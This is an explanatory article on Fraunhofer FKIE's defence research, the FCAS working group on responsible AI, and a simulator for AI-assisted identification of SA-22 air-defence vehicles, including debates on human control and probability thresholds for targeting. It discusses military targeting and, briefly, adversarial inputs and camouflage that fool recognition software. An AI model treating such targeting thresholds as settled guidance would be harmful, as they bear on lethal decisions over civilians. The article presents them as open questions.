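# Fraunhofer FKIE: German defence research on AI, autonomy and responsibility

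## The institute and its research before 2019

The Fraunhofer Institute for Communication, Information Processing and Ergonomics (FKIE) is a German defence research institute in Wachtberg, near Bonn. It belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the largest organisation for applied research in Europe. Its staff work on combining sensor data, command systems, secure communications, unmanned vehicles, and the interfaces soldiers use to operate these systems.

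In 2019 the institute and the aircraft maker Airbus set up a working group on the responsible use of new technologies in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), the German, French and Spanish programme for a new fighter, drones to accompany it and a network to connect them. The institute then helped build a simulator in which officers and pilots could try out AI-assisted target identification. It has also made agreements with the German army and navy. Germany and France gave up the joint fighter in June 2026. The work on responsibility drew on methods and military ties that go back to the 1960s.

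### Origins, funding and size

The Wachtberg campus dates from 1962, when the Federal Ministry of Defence decided to found an independent institute for the use of electronics and computers in weapon systems, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *60 years of military science research*. The institute's predecessors, known as FFM, FAT and IFE, later became part of a research society, FGAN. FGAN had three institutes and about 500 employees when the German Science Council, which advises German governments on research policy, proposed moving it into the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, according to CORDIS's *German Science Council recommends integration of FGAN into the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft*. FGAN's chairman, Ralf Dornhaus, welcomed the proposal as a chance to put the society's skills to more civil use. The transfer took place in 2009, when the institute took its present name.

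Until then the defence ministry had been the institute's only funder. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Gemeinsam in die Zukunft* (2024) reports that the institute has more than doubled in size since 2009, with more work for the ministry and a large amount of civil contract research, funded mostly by companies. Defence money can now reach the institute in two ways. The Federal Ministry of Defence's *Military Scientific Research Annual Report 2018* lists Fraunhofer among the organisations that receive shared government funding for defence research, and separately describes contracts and grants for single projects, which also go to industry and universities.

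The institute's director, Peter Martini, has described its goal as giving the armed forces superiority in information, command and combat. Its chief scientist, Wolfgang Koch, told Jürgen Dickmann of the car-technology publication DVN in June 2026 that researchers who leave go mostly to the institute's partners, the arms and electronics companies Rheinmetall, Hensoldt and Rohde & Schwarz. In its later work on responsibility, the institute's ties to the armed forces and these companies gave it access to the officers and engineers who would have to apply any ethical requirement, but also an interest in seeing the programmes go ahead.

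Koch put the staff at more than 650, up from around 80 some decades earlier. Part of the increase came from Fraunhofer INT in Euskirchen, which Fraunhofer's board decided in April 2024 to merge into FKIE. INT had advised the defence ministry for 50 years on technology trends and on the effects of nuclear and electromagnetic radiation. Koch also mentioned a new defence technology hub in Saxony. Martini has shared the leadership with Christoph Igel since 15 August 2026. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Christoph Igel Joins Fraunhofer FKIE’s Institute Management* (2026) connects the appointment with FKIE's standing as one of Fraunhofer's largest institutes for defence technology. Koch writes in a short profile that he represents the institute's research as a whole and heads the department for sensor data and information fusion.

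That department is one of eleven, at sites in Wachtberg, Bonn, Euskirchen, Leipzig and Aachen. Fraunhofer FKIE describes their common task as a chain in which sensors collect data, networks carry it securely, algorithms turn it into a picture of the situation, and the picture supports a decision. Other departments protect the hardware against radiation and the systems against cyberattack, or study the people who use the systems. Six departments worked together on one reconnaissance project. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Kompetenz in der Breite und Exzellenz im Detail*, the department for cognitive mobile systems coordinated the project and developed the control of the ground robots, while Koch's department contributed the unmanned aircraft.

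### Sensor data fusion

Sensor data fusion means combining uncertain reports from several sensors, and background knowledge, into one estimate of what is there. A radar may give an aircraft's distance precisely and its type poorly; a camera may do the reverse and be useless in fog. The underlying mathematics is Bayesian. Probability in this sense measures what someone knows, and it changes as evidence arrives. The University of Bonn's *What is Sensor Data and Information Fusion?*, an introduction from the university where Koch teaches, gives the rule in words. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and sensor data Z:

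P(H | Z) ∝ P(Z | H) × P(H)

P(H) is the prior, the belief in the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(Z | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, based on what engineers know about the sensor and its surroundings. The updated belief is the product of the two, scaled so that the probabilities of all the competing hypotheses add up to one.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one in ten vehicles on a road is hostile, and a sensor flags eight in ten hostile vehicles but also one in ten harmless ones. Of 100 vehicles, it will flag eight hostile and nine harmless ones, so the probability that a flagged vehicle is hostile is 8/17, or 47 per cent. If a second sensor of the same quality also flags the vehicle, the probability rises to 88 per cent, provided the two sensors err independently. If they tend to err on the same vehicles, the second flag adds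 little, and the true probability stays much closer to 47 per cent than to 88.

For moving objects, the calculation repeats with each new measurement. A Kalman filter, the standard algorithm, predicts where an aircraft should be now from its last estimated position and speed, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever of the two is less uncertain. When there are many aircraft in the sky, it is also unclear which echo came from which aircraft. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several possible assignments of echoes to aircraft until later data favour one of them.

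From 1965, Günther van Keuk worked at FFM, the institute's predecessor, on tracking aircraft with radar networks for German air traffic control. He was among the first to apply Kalman filtering to a single aircraft seen by radar, and later among the first to make multiple hypothesis tracking practical. In 1975 FFM set up what the University of Bonn page describes as Germany's first unit devoted solely to sensor data fusion, the forerunner of Koch's department. For many years the unit worked mainly on ELRA, an experimental radar that steered its beam electronically. The state of the existing tracks and a model of the threat determined the radar's next task. FCAS also uses an estimate of the situation to control its sensors, on a much larger scale.

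### Explicit models and learned ones

Van Keuk's generation wrote down what they knew as equations, describing for example how an aircraft can turn or what errors a radar makes. A neural network is instead a function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training sets those values from examples that people have labelled. By 2017 the institute was using both approaches, and its *Jahresbericht 2017* gave machine learning and AI special prominence among its methods.

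Wolfgang Koch told Dickmann that where experts can describe a process precisely in mathematical form, it is usually better to use that description than to have a system learn it again from data. He set out his reasons in more detail in a 2020 paper, *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems*. Military users often lack enough representative training data. Tiny, deliberate changes to an input can completely mislead a well-trained network; in the textbook example, a picture that any person would take for a panda is classified with high confidence as a gibbon. Networks provide correlations but no explanations. They can take in context, such as the purpose of a mission, only indirectly through their training data, whereas an engineer can put context directly into an explicit model and inspect it afterwards.

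Learned models are still needed, because nobody can write down equations for everything that makes a vehicle in a photograph look like a tank. In his 2019 article *Künstliche Intelligenz und Technische Autonomie*, Koch conceded that modelling is often too complex and proposed what he calls "AI in the Box", in which explicit reasoning encloses the learned components and limits the damage they can do. He has since become more positive about neural networks. In 2020 he ranked them as always second best, but by 2026 he was crediting them with breakthroughs in complex signal processing and chemical sensors, while still warning that they degrade without constant retraining.

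Surrounding a network with explicit reasoning has a weakness, though. Koch assigns learned algorithms to the question "What do I see?" and explicit ones to "What shall I do?". Target identification starts with the first question, so the explicit reasoning inherits the network's mistakes unless another source contradicts them. Explicit models can also fail if the real errors in the data differ from those their designers assumed. Koch acknowledges this and asks for systems that detect their own deficits and users who stay critical of those systems.

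### Rules of engagement as a design requirement

Drones had become a large part of the institute's work before 2019. Koch and Antweiler (2017) treated them as a threat to soldiers and the public in *Multiple sensor data fusion for drone defence*, while the project "Urban Close Air Support by Coordinated UAVs" (unmanned aerial vehicles) concerned friendly drones. In the project's ambush scenario, a roadside bomb stops a convoy in a city, and attackers open fire from positions that the soldiers cannot see. Several coordinated drones observe the areas hidden from the soldiers. They give the forward air controller, the soldier who directs air strikes from the ground, a picture of the situation and an estimate of the harm that a strike would do to bystanders.

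The convoy project was under way by 2019, when Koch described it in his article on FCAS. He gave no starting date and reported no trial, but described what the drones should make possible. A neighbouring project had apparently got further. Its ground robots and drones located hidden snipers by combining acoustic sensors with cameras that work in several wavelengths, and traced the enemy's radio transmitters.

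Koch wanted developers to take the rules of engagement into account right down to the design of the fusion algorithms. These rules are legally binding orders that set when and how force may be used, and they change from one mission to the next. His examples come from the law of war. Discrimination would require a target to be fully identified before it is engaged, and proportionality would require a weapon that matches the threat. He added precaution, and the requirement that every use of force be attributable to a person. Because such rules can become very complex, he expected commanders to need a "synthetic legal adviser", software that picks out the options the rules allow.

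Koch concluded from the scenario that armed drones can in principle offer more reliable reconnaissance and weapon control, up to the final decision to engage, than other weapons do. His argument is about what the technology permits, and he granted that irresponsible drones are also quite possible and that enemies may build them. He does not explain how to turn the rule into code. "Fully identified" might become a threshold on the updated probability, but somebody has to decide whether 88 per cent is enough, or 99, and what the system should do when the two sensors are not independent.

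A civil project from the same period shows what that step can look like. Its aim was to find a person carrying radioactive material through a railway station without identifying everybody else. Gamma-ray detectors register that a source is passing; cameras track where people walk; fusing the two over time singles out the carrier. Koch's group required that no biometric identification happen before there is a clear suspicion, and expressed the anonymity of everyone else as a property of the likelihood. For two people with positions x₁ and x₂, and measurements Z:

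ℓ(x₁, x₂; Z) = ℓ(x₂, x₁; Z)

Swapping the two changes nothing, so the measurements contain no information about who is who. Under fairly general assumptions, the updated probabilities keep the same symmetry. Koch thought an authority could even certify a system on this basis. An engineer can check the guarantee, but it covers only the tracking algorithm, and a camera can still film faces. The drone project had no equivalent guarantee for its rules of engagement.

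### FCAS, the targeting cycle and the human in the loop

FCAS offered a chance to try these ideas on a far larger scale. The French and German governments agreed on the programme in 2017, and Spain joined later. Its best-known part was a new manned fighter, led by the French manufacturer Dassault. Unmanned aircraft, or remote carriers, were to fly with the fighter, scout far ahead of it, draw fire away from the pilot and attack targets themselves. The combat cloud was to share and process data among these aircraft and older ones such as the Eurofighter. Airbus led on the remote carriers and the overall architecture. Koch told Dickmann that the institute's early work on networking radars into a single air picture had been about what people would now call a combat cloud.

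Military planners divide an attack into a targeting cycle of six steps: find (detect something), fix (establish where and what it is), track (follow it), target (select a weapon and obtain approval), engage (attack) and assess (check the result). Sensor data fusion contributes most to the first three. *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, a white paper by the Airbus engineers Azzano, Boria and colleagues, places the AI that detects and identifies potential targets in the find and fix steps. Software may therefore have determined which objects a pilot considers long before anyone releases a weapon.

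The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, which means the machine cannot take a given step until a person approves it. Azzano and colleagues distinguish this from a human on the loop, who watches the system act and can intervene, and a human out of the loop, who cannot intervene. The labels apply to single steps, so an aircraft may navigate by itself and still need a pilot's approval to fire. A person in the loop may still lack the time or information to refuse. Meaningful human control is a more demanding standard because it requires that the person have enough understanding, time and power to answer for what the weapon does.

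A March 2019 concept paper for the future working group, which accompanied Koch's article, cited the defence ministry's 2016 aviation strategy, under which weapons may be used only under human control. But it added that fast attacks by autonomous weapons might make it necessary to adjust a system's autonomy to human reaction times. Koch went further in 2020, arguing that fully automated weapons may be justifiable, even necessary, in certain well-defined situations, provided that a person remains accountable. According to the FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* for October 2020, Thomas Grohs, the chief architect of FCAS at Airbus, promised faster decisions with the human in the loop. But he said there was not yet an ethical guideline on how far the system might take decisions away from the operator.

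## 2019 to 2023: the working group on responsibility in FCAS

The working group had set out to supply the ethical guideline that Grohs found missing in October 2020. When Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE presented the group to the public, the institute said the group's task was to "define and propose" ethical and legal guard rails for FCAS.

The members first met on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. Koch presented the idea with Florian Keisinger, who ran Airbus's campaign for FCAS, and Yvonne Hofstetter, a lawyer, author and software entrepreneur. Grohs explained the planned system, a colonel from the defence ministry set out what the customer needed, and other speakers covered geopolitics, international law and ethics. The group launched publicly on 14 May 2020 with an online panel discussion. The defence publication Janes (2020) reported that the group had 17 experts and would last as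 long as the programme.

### Members and meetings

The FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* lists the agendas and participants of the meetings up to March 2023. Seven of the 21 participants at Bad Aibling worked for the defence ministry, the foreign ministry or the foreign intelligence service (BND), and three for Airbus. Most of the others were academics or think-tank researchers, including the international lawyer Helmut Aust, the theologian Ellen Ueberschär and Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr's university in Munich. Those who joined later included Bruno Kahl, president of the BND; Franz-Josef Overbeck, Catholic bishop for the armed forces; General Ansgar Rieks, deputy chief of the air force; the novelist Nora Bossong; Anja Dahlmann, a researcher on peace and security; and staff of several political foundations.

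The founders, Keisinger and Koch, had planned two meetings a year, but 2021 was the only year with two working meetings. By March 2023 the group had held six in all, plus a workshop on applied ethics at a Protestant church office in Berlin. Its website has no record of a later meeting. In May 2026 the newest minutes on the home page, the FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, were still those of March 2023. Koch was still describing the group's current investigations in 2024, so the members may have gone on meeting without publishing anything.

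The minutes name the people who gave prepared talks but do not identify who spoke in the discussions, so a reader cannot tell whether a particular doubt came from a general or a peace researcher. Sauer attended every working meeting and Dahlmann all but the first, but the published minutes attribute no argument to either.

### How independent was the group?

Fraunhofer FKIE called the panel independent. Its members were unpaid and answered only to their consciences. Outsiders could learn about an arms programme at an early stage from the panel's minutes.

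The set-up around them was less independent. Airbus and the institute, which convened the group, both had an interest in seeing FCAS go ahead. Two successive heads of Airbus's defence division welcomed the members, and Keisinger also co-wrote the Airbus paper that the group discussed in April 2021. The slides for that paper, the FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), describe the forum as "driven by Airbus and Fraunhofer". Many other members worked for the ministry that was buying the system. Members could speak freely, but the programme's participants had set the terms.

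Those terms dealt more with how to build FCAS than with whether to build it. The minutes of October 2021 record one warning against turning the discussion into a yes or no to AI, because AI was already everywhere. Koch had similarly written in 2020 that research in his own field, information fusion, does not consider whether defence systems should be developed.

The group could propose guard rails, but nothing obliged Airbus or the ministry to adopt them. John Reyels, a foreign ministry official, told the October 2020 meeting that it would be a disaster if nobody implemented what the group was discussing. The published minutes contain no agreed list of guard rails. The group's visible products are articles, the simulator for AI-assisted target identification, and *Bundeswehr of the Future*, an anthology edited by Lammert and Koch, to which many members contributed.

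### France and Spain

The group was also German, although FCAS was a multinational programme. According to the FCAS Forum, Reyels described in October 2020 how France differed from Germany. The French public is less wary of military technology, and the armed forces have kept their prestige. France has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and it regards intervention abroad as a duty. Because it strictly separates church and state, there is little debate about values in defence. But both countries wanted people to keep control of weapons, and Reyels quoted the French defence minister, Florence Parly, who had promised that the Terminator would not march in the 14 July parade.

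France already had a defence ethics committee. One participant at the meeting estimated that about 80 per cent of its members came from the defence ministry, and noted that the public had seen little of its work. Reyels advised offering France guidelines instead of binding rules and keeping Germany's domestic quarrels out of the discussions. The working group's members agreed that both partners should join soon.

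They planned to bring in French and Spanish participants in October 2021. One Spanish officer came, Colonel Luis Villar, the head of his ministry's FCAS office, and said Spain wanted a larger part in the discussion. He does not appear in the later participant lists. No French ministry, university or company appears in any of them, not even Dassault, which led the work on the fighter. According to the FCAS Forum (2021), participants heard that France had its own procedures, and they hoped the two discussions would converge.

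Germany and France did find common ground at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In June 2021 they jointly proposed that states renounce lethal weapons operating completely outside a human chain of command. Other weapons with autonomous functions would have to remain under sufficient human control. The proposal left open what "sufficient" would mean in a cockpit, a question on which the working group might have helped both countries.

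### Koch's concept of responsibility

Koch answers that question most fully in a chapter by Koch and Keisinger (2024) in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*. It starts from the meaning of "responsible", which is to owe a response, originally to a judge, for what one has done. Koch and Keisinger argue that only a person who decides freely can owe one. Machines, however sophisticated, remain "something" and never become "somebody", so a targeting program can be well or badly made but cannot act responsibly or irresponsibly.

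Responsibility also connects the person who bears it with the people who depend on and have to trust in that person's care, and with an authority that can demand a justification afterwards. A commander, for example, might be responsible for soldiers and bystanders, and answer to a superior or a court for an attack. In Koch's account, researchers, developers, certifying officials and mission planners also bear responsibility, long before takeoff.

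Another issue is speed, which the group's concept paper had already raised in 2019. Koch's example is a frigate under attack from missiles that fly just above the water and come into view very late. The ship's defences evaluate the threat and assign weapons automatically. But the commander deliberately switched them on, after other people had set their parameters, and would not switch them on when arriving in Kiel during the city's maritime festival.

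Koch concludes that a human in the loop is too narrow a requirement. Writing for the Heinrich Böll Foundation in December 2021, he called it misleading for official documents to demand that an operator be able to intervene immediately at all times. In his view, even where full automation is justified, designers must guarantee that a "distinct somebody" is always responsible. They should also give that person reflective assistance, for checking whether the machine's picture of the situation is true, and normative assistance, for checking whether an action complies with the rules.

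The frigate is a favourable case because its targets are missiles, the sea around it is mostly empty, and one officer controls the switch. A remote carrier searching for air-defence trucks on a road used by civilian lorries has none of these advantages. Koch seems to have seen the difference, since in 2020, when he asked which tasks one may delegate, he distinguished autonomous weapons used against machines from those used against people.

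Koch and Keisinger also accept that some of the law cannot be written as code. Drawing on comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer, they name proportionality, which requires somebody to weigh values. The ban on attacking civilians might be coded as a threshold, so that the system could treat a target as a combatant only above a certain probability. Military reporting already uses "possibly" to mean below 30 per cent, "likely" for 30 to 90, and "probable" for above 90. But Koch and Keisinger admit that such a threshold might amount to accepting two civilians attacked in every 100 attacks. A legal comment at the October 2021 meeting was that rules of engagement will never name a percentage, and that the person who acts has to be sure and is legally responsible.

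### Overbeck's objection and the replies

Bishop Overbeck agreed with Koch that a machine cannot bear responsibility. At the October 2020 meeting, he warned that the human decision-maker could easily disappear behind an autonomous system, and that emotional distance makes the moral conflict worse. He argued that soldiers owe a duty of care to enemy combatants as well as civilians, especially when they do not know exactly whom they are harming. With full autonomy, he said, nobody would feel responsible. He also thought that following a norm is not enough, because the person who applies it must also judge with their own conscience.

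A design can guarantee that every decision has a named person responsible for it. Overbeck wanted that person to understand the decision and experience it as their own, which is much harder to guarantee. Koch's wider chain of responsible people may even make the problem worse, because if a programmer, a certifier, a planner and a pilot each answer for a part, each can blame the others.

The pilot's place in the chain is the most exposed. In April 2021 the working group discussed a first sketch of the simulator, which allowed 30 seconds for a decision. One participant called this very unrealistic. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021) puts the usual time in a cockpit at around three to five seconds. Others replied that the pilot would have more time to decide because FCAS would take over much of the flying and process the data earlier. That is possible,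 but the programme also promised faster attacks, and a commander could use the seconds saved either to give the pilot more time or to attack sooner.

Hälterlein and Weber (2024), in *Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages*, raise a problem that more time would not solve. People and machines change each other in use, and software that learns keeps adapting to its users. A developer or certifier may therefore have to answer for a system that no longer behaves as it did when they approved it, and an operator's judgement may come to be shaped by using the machine.

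Koch and Rieks replied to such worries in a 2024 interview with Ethics and Armed Forces, *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*. Koch insisted that responsibility lies with whoever uses, builds or designs the machine. He considered "meaningful human control" as open to interpretation as any legal term. He said explainable AI could at least turn the black box into a grey one. For what remains unexplained, he compared the operator to a hunter who does not know what goes on inside his dog but has trained with it and knows how to use it.

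Rieks preferred the term because it offers a middle way between people who want to ban the technology and people who want no limits. He thinks people can stay in the loop only with AI's help, whereas critics argue that armies must do without AI because people cannot keep up with it. In his view, the pilot must always be able to override the machine. His example is the 2009 landing of an airliner on the Hudson River, which he thinks a computer would almost certainly have rejected.

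But Rieks also cited a counterexample, the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in 2002. An air traffic controller had intervened, although the aircraft's anti-collision systems would have kept them apart. Aviation has since given the technology priority in cases of doubt. Rieks also said that others will blame operators for trusting the AI if it was wrong and for ignoring it if it was right. He wants the AI to indicate how certain it is, and the armed forces to tolerate honest mistakes. Civil aviation deals with liability by making failures extremely rare and insuring against the rest. He conceded that this becomes difficult with a system of systems, which FCAS was to be.

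The group itself was no closer to an answer in March 2023, when somebody asked who is responsible if the human in the loop makes a mistake. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) records the reply that there would be investigations, that failures could occur anywhere in the chain of command, and that the armed forces would need new doctrines. This is realistic, but it falls well short of a design that identifies a "distinct somebody" in advance.

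### The Airbus engineers' paper

If responsibility begins with the developers, they need to know which parts of the system need the most care. As a first step, in 2021 Azzano and colleagues selected eight uses of AI in FCAS.

| Use of AI | What the software would do | The engineers' view |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and execution | Plan the mission and replan it in flight | Could become critical |
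| Target detection, recognition and identification | Find and identify potential targets | Could become critical |
| Situational awareness | Assemble a shared picture of the tactical situation | Could become critical |
| Guidance, navigation and control | Steer swarms of aircraft | Could become critical |
| Threat assessment and aiming | Analyse threats and aim weapons | Could become critical |
| Cyber security | Detect anomalies and attacks on networks | Relatively uncritical |
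| Operator training | Help to train the users | Relatively uncritical |
| Life-cycle cost | Analyse production, maintenance and logistics data | Relatively uncritical |

The engineers warned that such a list does not separate safe uses from dangerous ones, because the uses depend on one another. For instance, the picture of the situation may go to a pilot's display or straight into automated mission planning, where an error in the picture can change the plan before anybody has looked at it.

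They then tried out a checklist of 131 questions in seven categories, which a European Commission expert group had written for civilian AI. One question is whether independent third parties can audit the system. The engineers applied only the transparency and accountability categories, and only to target identification, and found about 90 per cent of the questions fully applicable. They left human oversight for later, although the paper mainly demands meaningful human control at the cardinal points of the design. The paper also concedes that faster decisions may escalate a fight, since each side sees its window of opportunity shrinking.

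The reception in April 2021 was mixed. One participant said that the checklist would suit Facebook just as well and could not lead to "ethics by design". The participant wanted the group to examine individual uses closely with the pilots and give the engineers specific requirements. Outside the group, Carron, one of the paper's authors, presented it at a French AI conference in *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (Carron, 2021), and the European Defence Agency (2025) gave it its own section in a white paper.

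### Value-based engineering and IEEE 7000

Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna, had shown the group a more demanding method, value-based engineering, in October 2020. It starts by defining the system's boundaries and whom the system affects, directly or indirectly. Developers and those affected collect the values at stake, sometimes as many as 200. Managers rank them and publicly commit to a few core values. The engineers then break each value down into qualities that people can recognise and technical features that produce them.

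One of Spiekermann's examples is a talking teddy bear. Its core value is wellbeing. Being humanlike is a quality that serves wellbeing, and speech recognition is the feature that makes the bear humanlike. That feature might also harm another value, privacy, because it puts a microphone in a nursery. The engineers would then write a requirement to limit the danger, and record the value, the threat and the remedy in a register that auditors can check later.

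Spiekermann asked whether FCAS was about protection or power, and the participants answered that it needed both. Some doubted that the method would produce more than another list of corporate principles, and asked who would pay for it under the programme's time and cost pressure. Others thought it would help just to have managers write down their decisions and sign them jointly.

The engineers' association IEEE published the method as a standard, IEEE 7000, in September 2021. The working group had looked to it as a possible framework for FCAS. The FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) shows that by October 2022 participants thought the standard might not be fully applicable. They hoped that another in the same series would fit better, perhaps one they could help to shape. The minutes of March 2023 repeat the doubt and record that the standard was first meant for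 civilian use. They also record that participants heard reasons, but do not include them.

Some are easy to guess from the ten principles that Koch (2023), in *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung*, showed at that meeting. An organisation that follows the method avoids partners it cannot control, plans openly with its critics, publishes its priorities and considers not investing at all. In FCAS three governments chose the partners, much of the design was secret, and the engineers did not decide whether to invest. Nobody was going to consult the enemy's soldiers, who would have been the people most directly affected.

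Koch's slides also describe a problem for any standard. An authority certifies a product against a description of what it should do, but nobody can write a very detailed description for a learned system. Engineers also can't test a deep neural network piece by piece, as they can ordinary software. Koch proposed certifying mainly the development process, with ethical and legal compliance as part of it. He later told Dickmann (2026) that a major German drone programme had failed because nobody had considered approval from the outset.

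Hofstetter, who had helped present the idea at Bad Aibling but appears in no later list of participants, used IEEE 7000 elsewhere. *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023) applies it to the leadership philosophy of the German armed forces, which binds soldiers to the constitution and to their own conscience. Hofstetter and Verbovszky interviewed ten officers about what this philosophy would require of AI. The sample was too small to be representative, and all ten served in the German armed forces, whereas FCAS was meant for three countries. The officers named many different values, and one maintained that the Bundeswehr would win by working at machine speed, which meant taking the human out of the loop. Hofstetter and Verbovszky blame much of the developers' difficulty on the imprecise language people use to talk about values.

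## 2021 to 2023: a simulator for AI-assisted target identification

The working group hoped to make its discussions more concrete by letting officers and pilots try the technology. In April 2021 it decided to build the Ethical AI Demonstrator, according to the timeline in Koch and Grohs's *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* (2023). Airbus gave the contract to Fraunhofer FKIE and the Munich company Data Machine Intelligence Solutions, and former fighter pilots worked with them. The goal, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's August 2021 press release *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, was to lay the foundations for the certification and ethical approval of FCAS. The group discussed version 1.0 of the demonstrator in October 2022 and version 2.0 in March 2023.

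### The search for air-defence vehicles

The user plays the operator of a drone that flies ahead of the main force to look for SA-22s, Russian air-defence vehicles also known as Pantsir. An SA-22 is a lorry with a radar, twelve missiles and two double-barrelled cannons, and can fire four to six seconds after picking up a target. According to the first mock-up, in FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), these vehicles are hard to identify from the air because they look like many civilian lorries and many of the army's own. The crew can also hide the weapons under a tarpaulin, and the United Arab Emirates has SA-22s on German-made lorries.

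In October 2021, further slides from the FCAS Forum placed the scenario near Affoltern am Albis in Switzerland. The mission is to destroy an enemy power relay station. Two SA-22 batteries guard it, two more are moving in, and army convoys passing through the area distract from the batteries. The user has to check as many of the AI's detections as possible before the enemy finds the drone and shoots it down.

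*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that the partners built. Airbus produced the video in its pilot-training simulator and supplied the recognition software. A neural network in that software picks out visual features, and a separate classifier uses them to identify the type of vehicle. The detections appear as marks in the video, and the user confirms each one, rejects it or flags it for further investigation.

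In the April mock-up, the buttons had read "Engage" and "Ignore". With the new labels, the exercise covered identification instead of the decision to attack that follows it. This suits the find and fix steps of the targeting cycle, where the software does most of its work. But it also removed the decision that had troubled Bishop Overbeck, and a user who is only confirming a label may take less care than one who is about to fire. Koch (2024), in *Information Fusion for Defence*, confirmed that the project had so far examined only how users observe and interpret a situation, not how they decide and act.

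In *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, Koch (2022) planned for users to do the task both with and without AI. An experiment could have measured how many SA-22s they found, how many harmless lorries they mistook for hostile ones, and how long they took. The interface collects users' reactions, but the partners have published no user tests, so there are no figures for any of these measures. Osswald and colleagues also do not report how often the recognition software is right.

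In March 2023, Koch and Grohs proposed an extension to gather air force feedback in an FCAS prototyping laboratory. A later Fraunhofer research theme, *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)*, builds on earlier work of this kind and keeps the aim of "ethical and legal compliance by design". Koch told Ethics and Armed Forces in 2024 that the demonstrator gives soldiers an idea of what AI can and cannot do, and helps the air force, researchers and industry work out what they should require of it. A demonstration may be enough for these purposes, but certification would require measurements.

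### Reflective and normative assistance

Koch's design centres on an optional dialogue that the user can open for any object the AI has marked. Two of its functions provide reflective assistance, which helps the user check whether the machine's picture of the situation is true. One enlarges the image and highlights the parts that led to the classification. The other shows how much each sensor contributed, which of them "tipped the scales", and how confident the system is in each. Normative assistance is a test against the rules of engagement, as far as ordinary rule-based software can perform one.

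Osswald and colleagues describe only the highlighting. Airbus had supplied its recognition software as a black box, so the partners needed a method that works without access to the software's internals. They chose LIME, which makes many altered copies of an image, runs the software on each and fits a simple model to the results. This model shows which parts of the image changed the software's answer most, and the user sees them as a heatmap. If the heatmap highlights the lorry's roof, the user can look for a radar there, but if it highlights the road next to the lorry, something has probably gone wrong.

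A heatmap shows where the software found its evidence, but not why that evidence points to an SA-22. Hälterlein and Weber make this objection in *Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages*, asking how a user is supposed to know that the highlighted shapes are a radar and a cannon, or that they belong to an SA-22 rather than another military vehicle. The April slides had already included the question of whether the features that mattered most to the software actually caused the result.

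Highlighting also does not help users find a vehicle that the software has missed. The working group heard in October 2022 that good camouflage can deceive automatic target recognition. In Koch's design, only the AI designated targets. He wanted to examine manual designation too, because people might find AI-only designation unethical. Manual designation would also have a practical use, because a user who can only respond to the AI's suggestions cannot report an SA-22 that the AI has missed under a tarpaulin.

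The sensor view could have been the most useful part of the dialogue. Unlike a civilian lorry, an SA-22 searching for aircraft emits radar signals, so an intercepted signal is a different kind of evidence from a camera image. The October mock-up had a field for signals intelligence and another for the rules of engagement, which showed a green tick. Koch wanted users to be able to ask for the reasons behind such a result. Without them, a tick could mislead, because the software checks only the simpler rules and a user in a hurry may think it means the attack is lawful.

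### Turning legal rules into thresholds

The legal thresholds that Koch and Keisinger describe rest on a thesis already in Koch's 2022 paper, which also drew on Singer's comments. Koch argued that engineers can build a system that complies with a legal rule if they can express the rule in measurable criteria. A no-fly zone is an easy case because the system needs only a position, whereas it needs a probability to apply the ban on attacking civilians.

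Koch attached conditions to this. Engineers would have to test the system in simulations and in real life, and outsiders would have to audit it. If anybody tampered with the controls, a lock would block every automated weapon until somebody released the lock with a special key. The armed forces could still adjust some parameters for a particular use.

The October mock-up shows a figure of 83 per cent beside one of the vehicles. On the military reporting scale, that is only "likely", since "probable" begins above 90 per cent. If commanders allowed attacks from 90 per cent upwards, and the probabilities were accurate, up to ten attacks in 100 could hit the wrong target. Koch's figure of two civilians attacked in every 100 attacks corresponds to a much stricter limit of 98 per cent.

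A stricter limit protects more civilians, but it also spares more real SA-22s, which can then shoot down the aircraft that follow. Whoever sets the limit has to weigh one harm against the other. Proportionality requires a similar comparison, between expected harm to civilians and military advantage, which Koch had ruled out for software. So even when engineers can turn a rule into a threshold, setting it requires a judgement that they cannot make for the commander.

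Koch proposed starting with software that checks the simple rules and leaves the complex ones to people. The software could take over more of the complex rules as operators came to understand and trust it. But their trust would not show that it had become better at weighing lives. In the 2024 interview Koch sounded more confident, saying that algorithms can already determine what complies with the law and the rules of engagement. But he also mentioned a law on shooting down aircraft held by terrorists, which was meant to relieve the pilot by providing a set of rules. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had overturned it, and Koch understood the judgment as a ban on turning such decisions into an algorithm.

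The working group asked in October 2022, and again in March 2023, whether an AI has to understand a rule or only comply with it. The minutes contain no answer. If machines are "something" and never "somebody", as Koch holds, they can only comply. Engineers can test for compliance in the cases they have thought of. In other cases the difference between understanding and compliance may matter a great deal, for example if the crew of an SA-22 is trying to surrender and nobody designed the software to recognise surrender.

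The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain what an autonomous weapon does, they lack control over its effects, and the weapon may be indiscriminate by nature. A person confirms every target in the demonstrator, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The objection would apply only if that confirmation became a formality.

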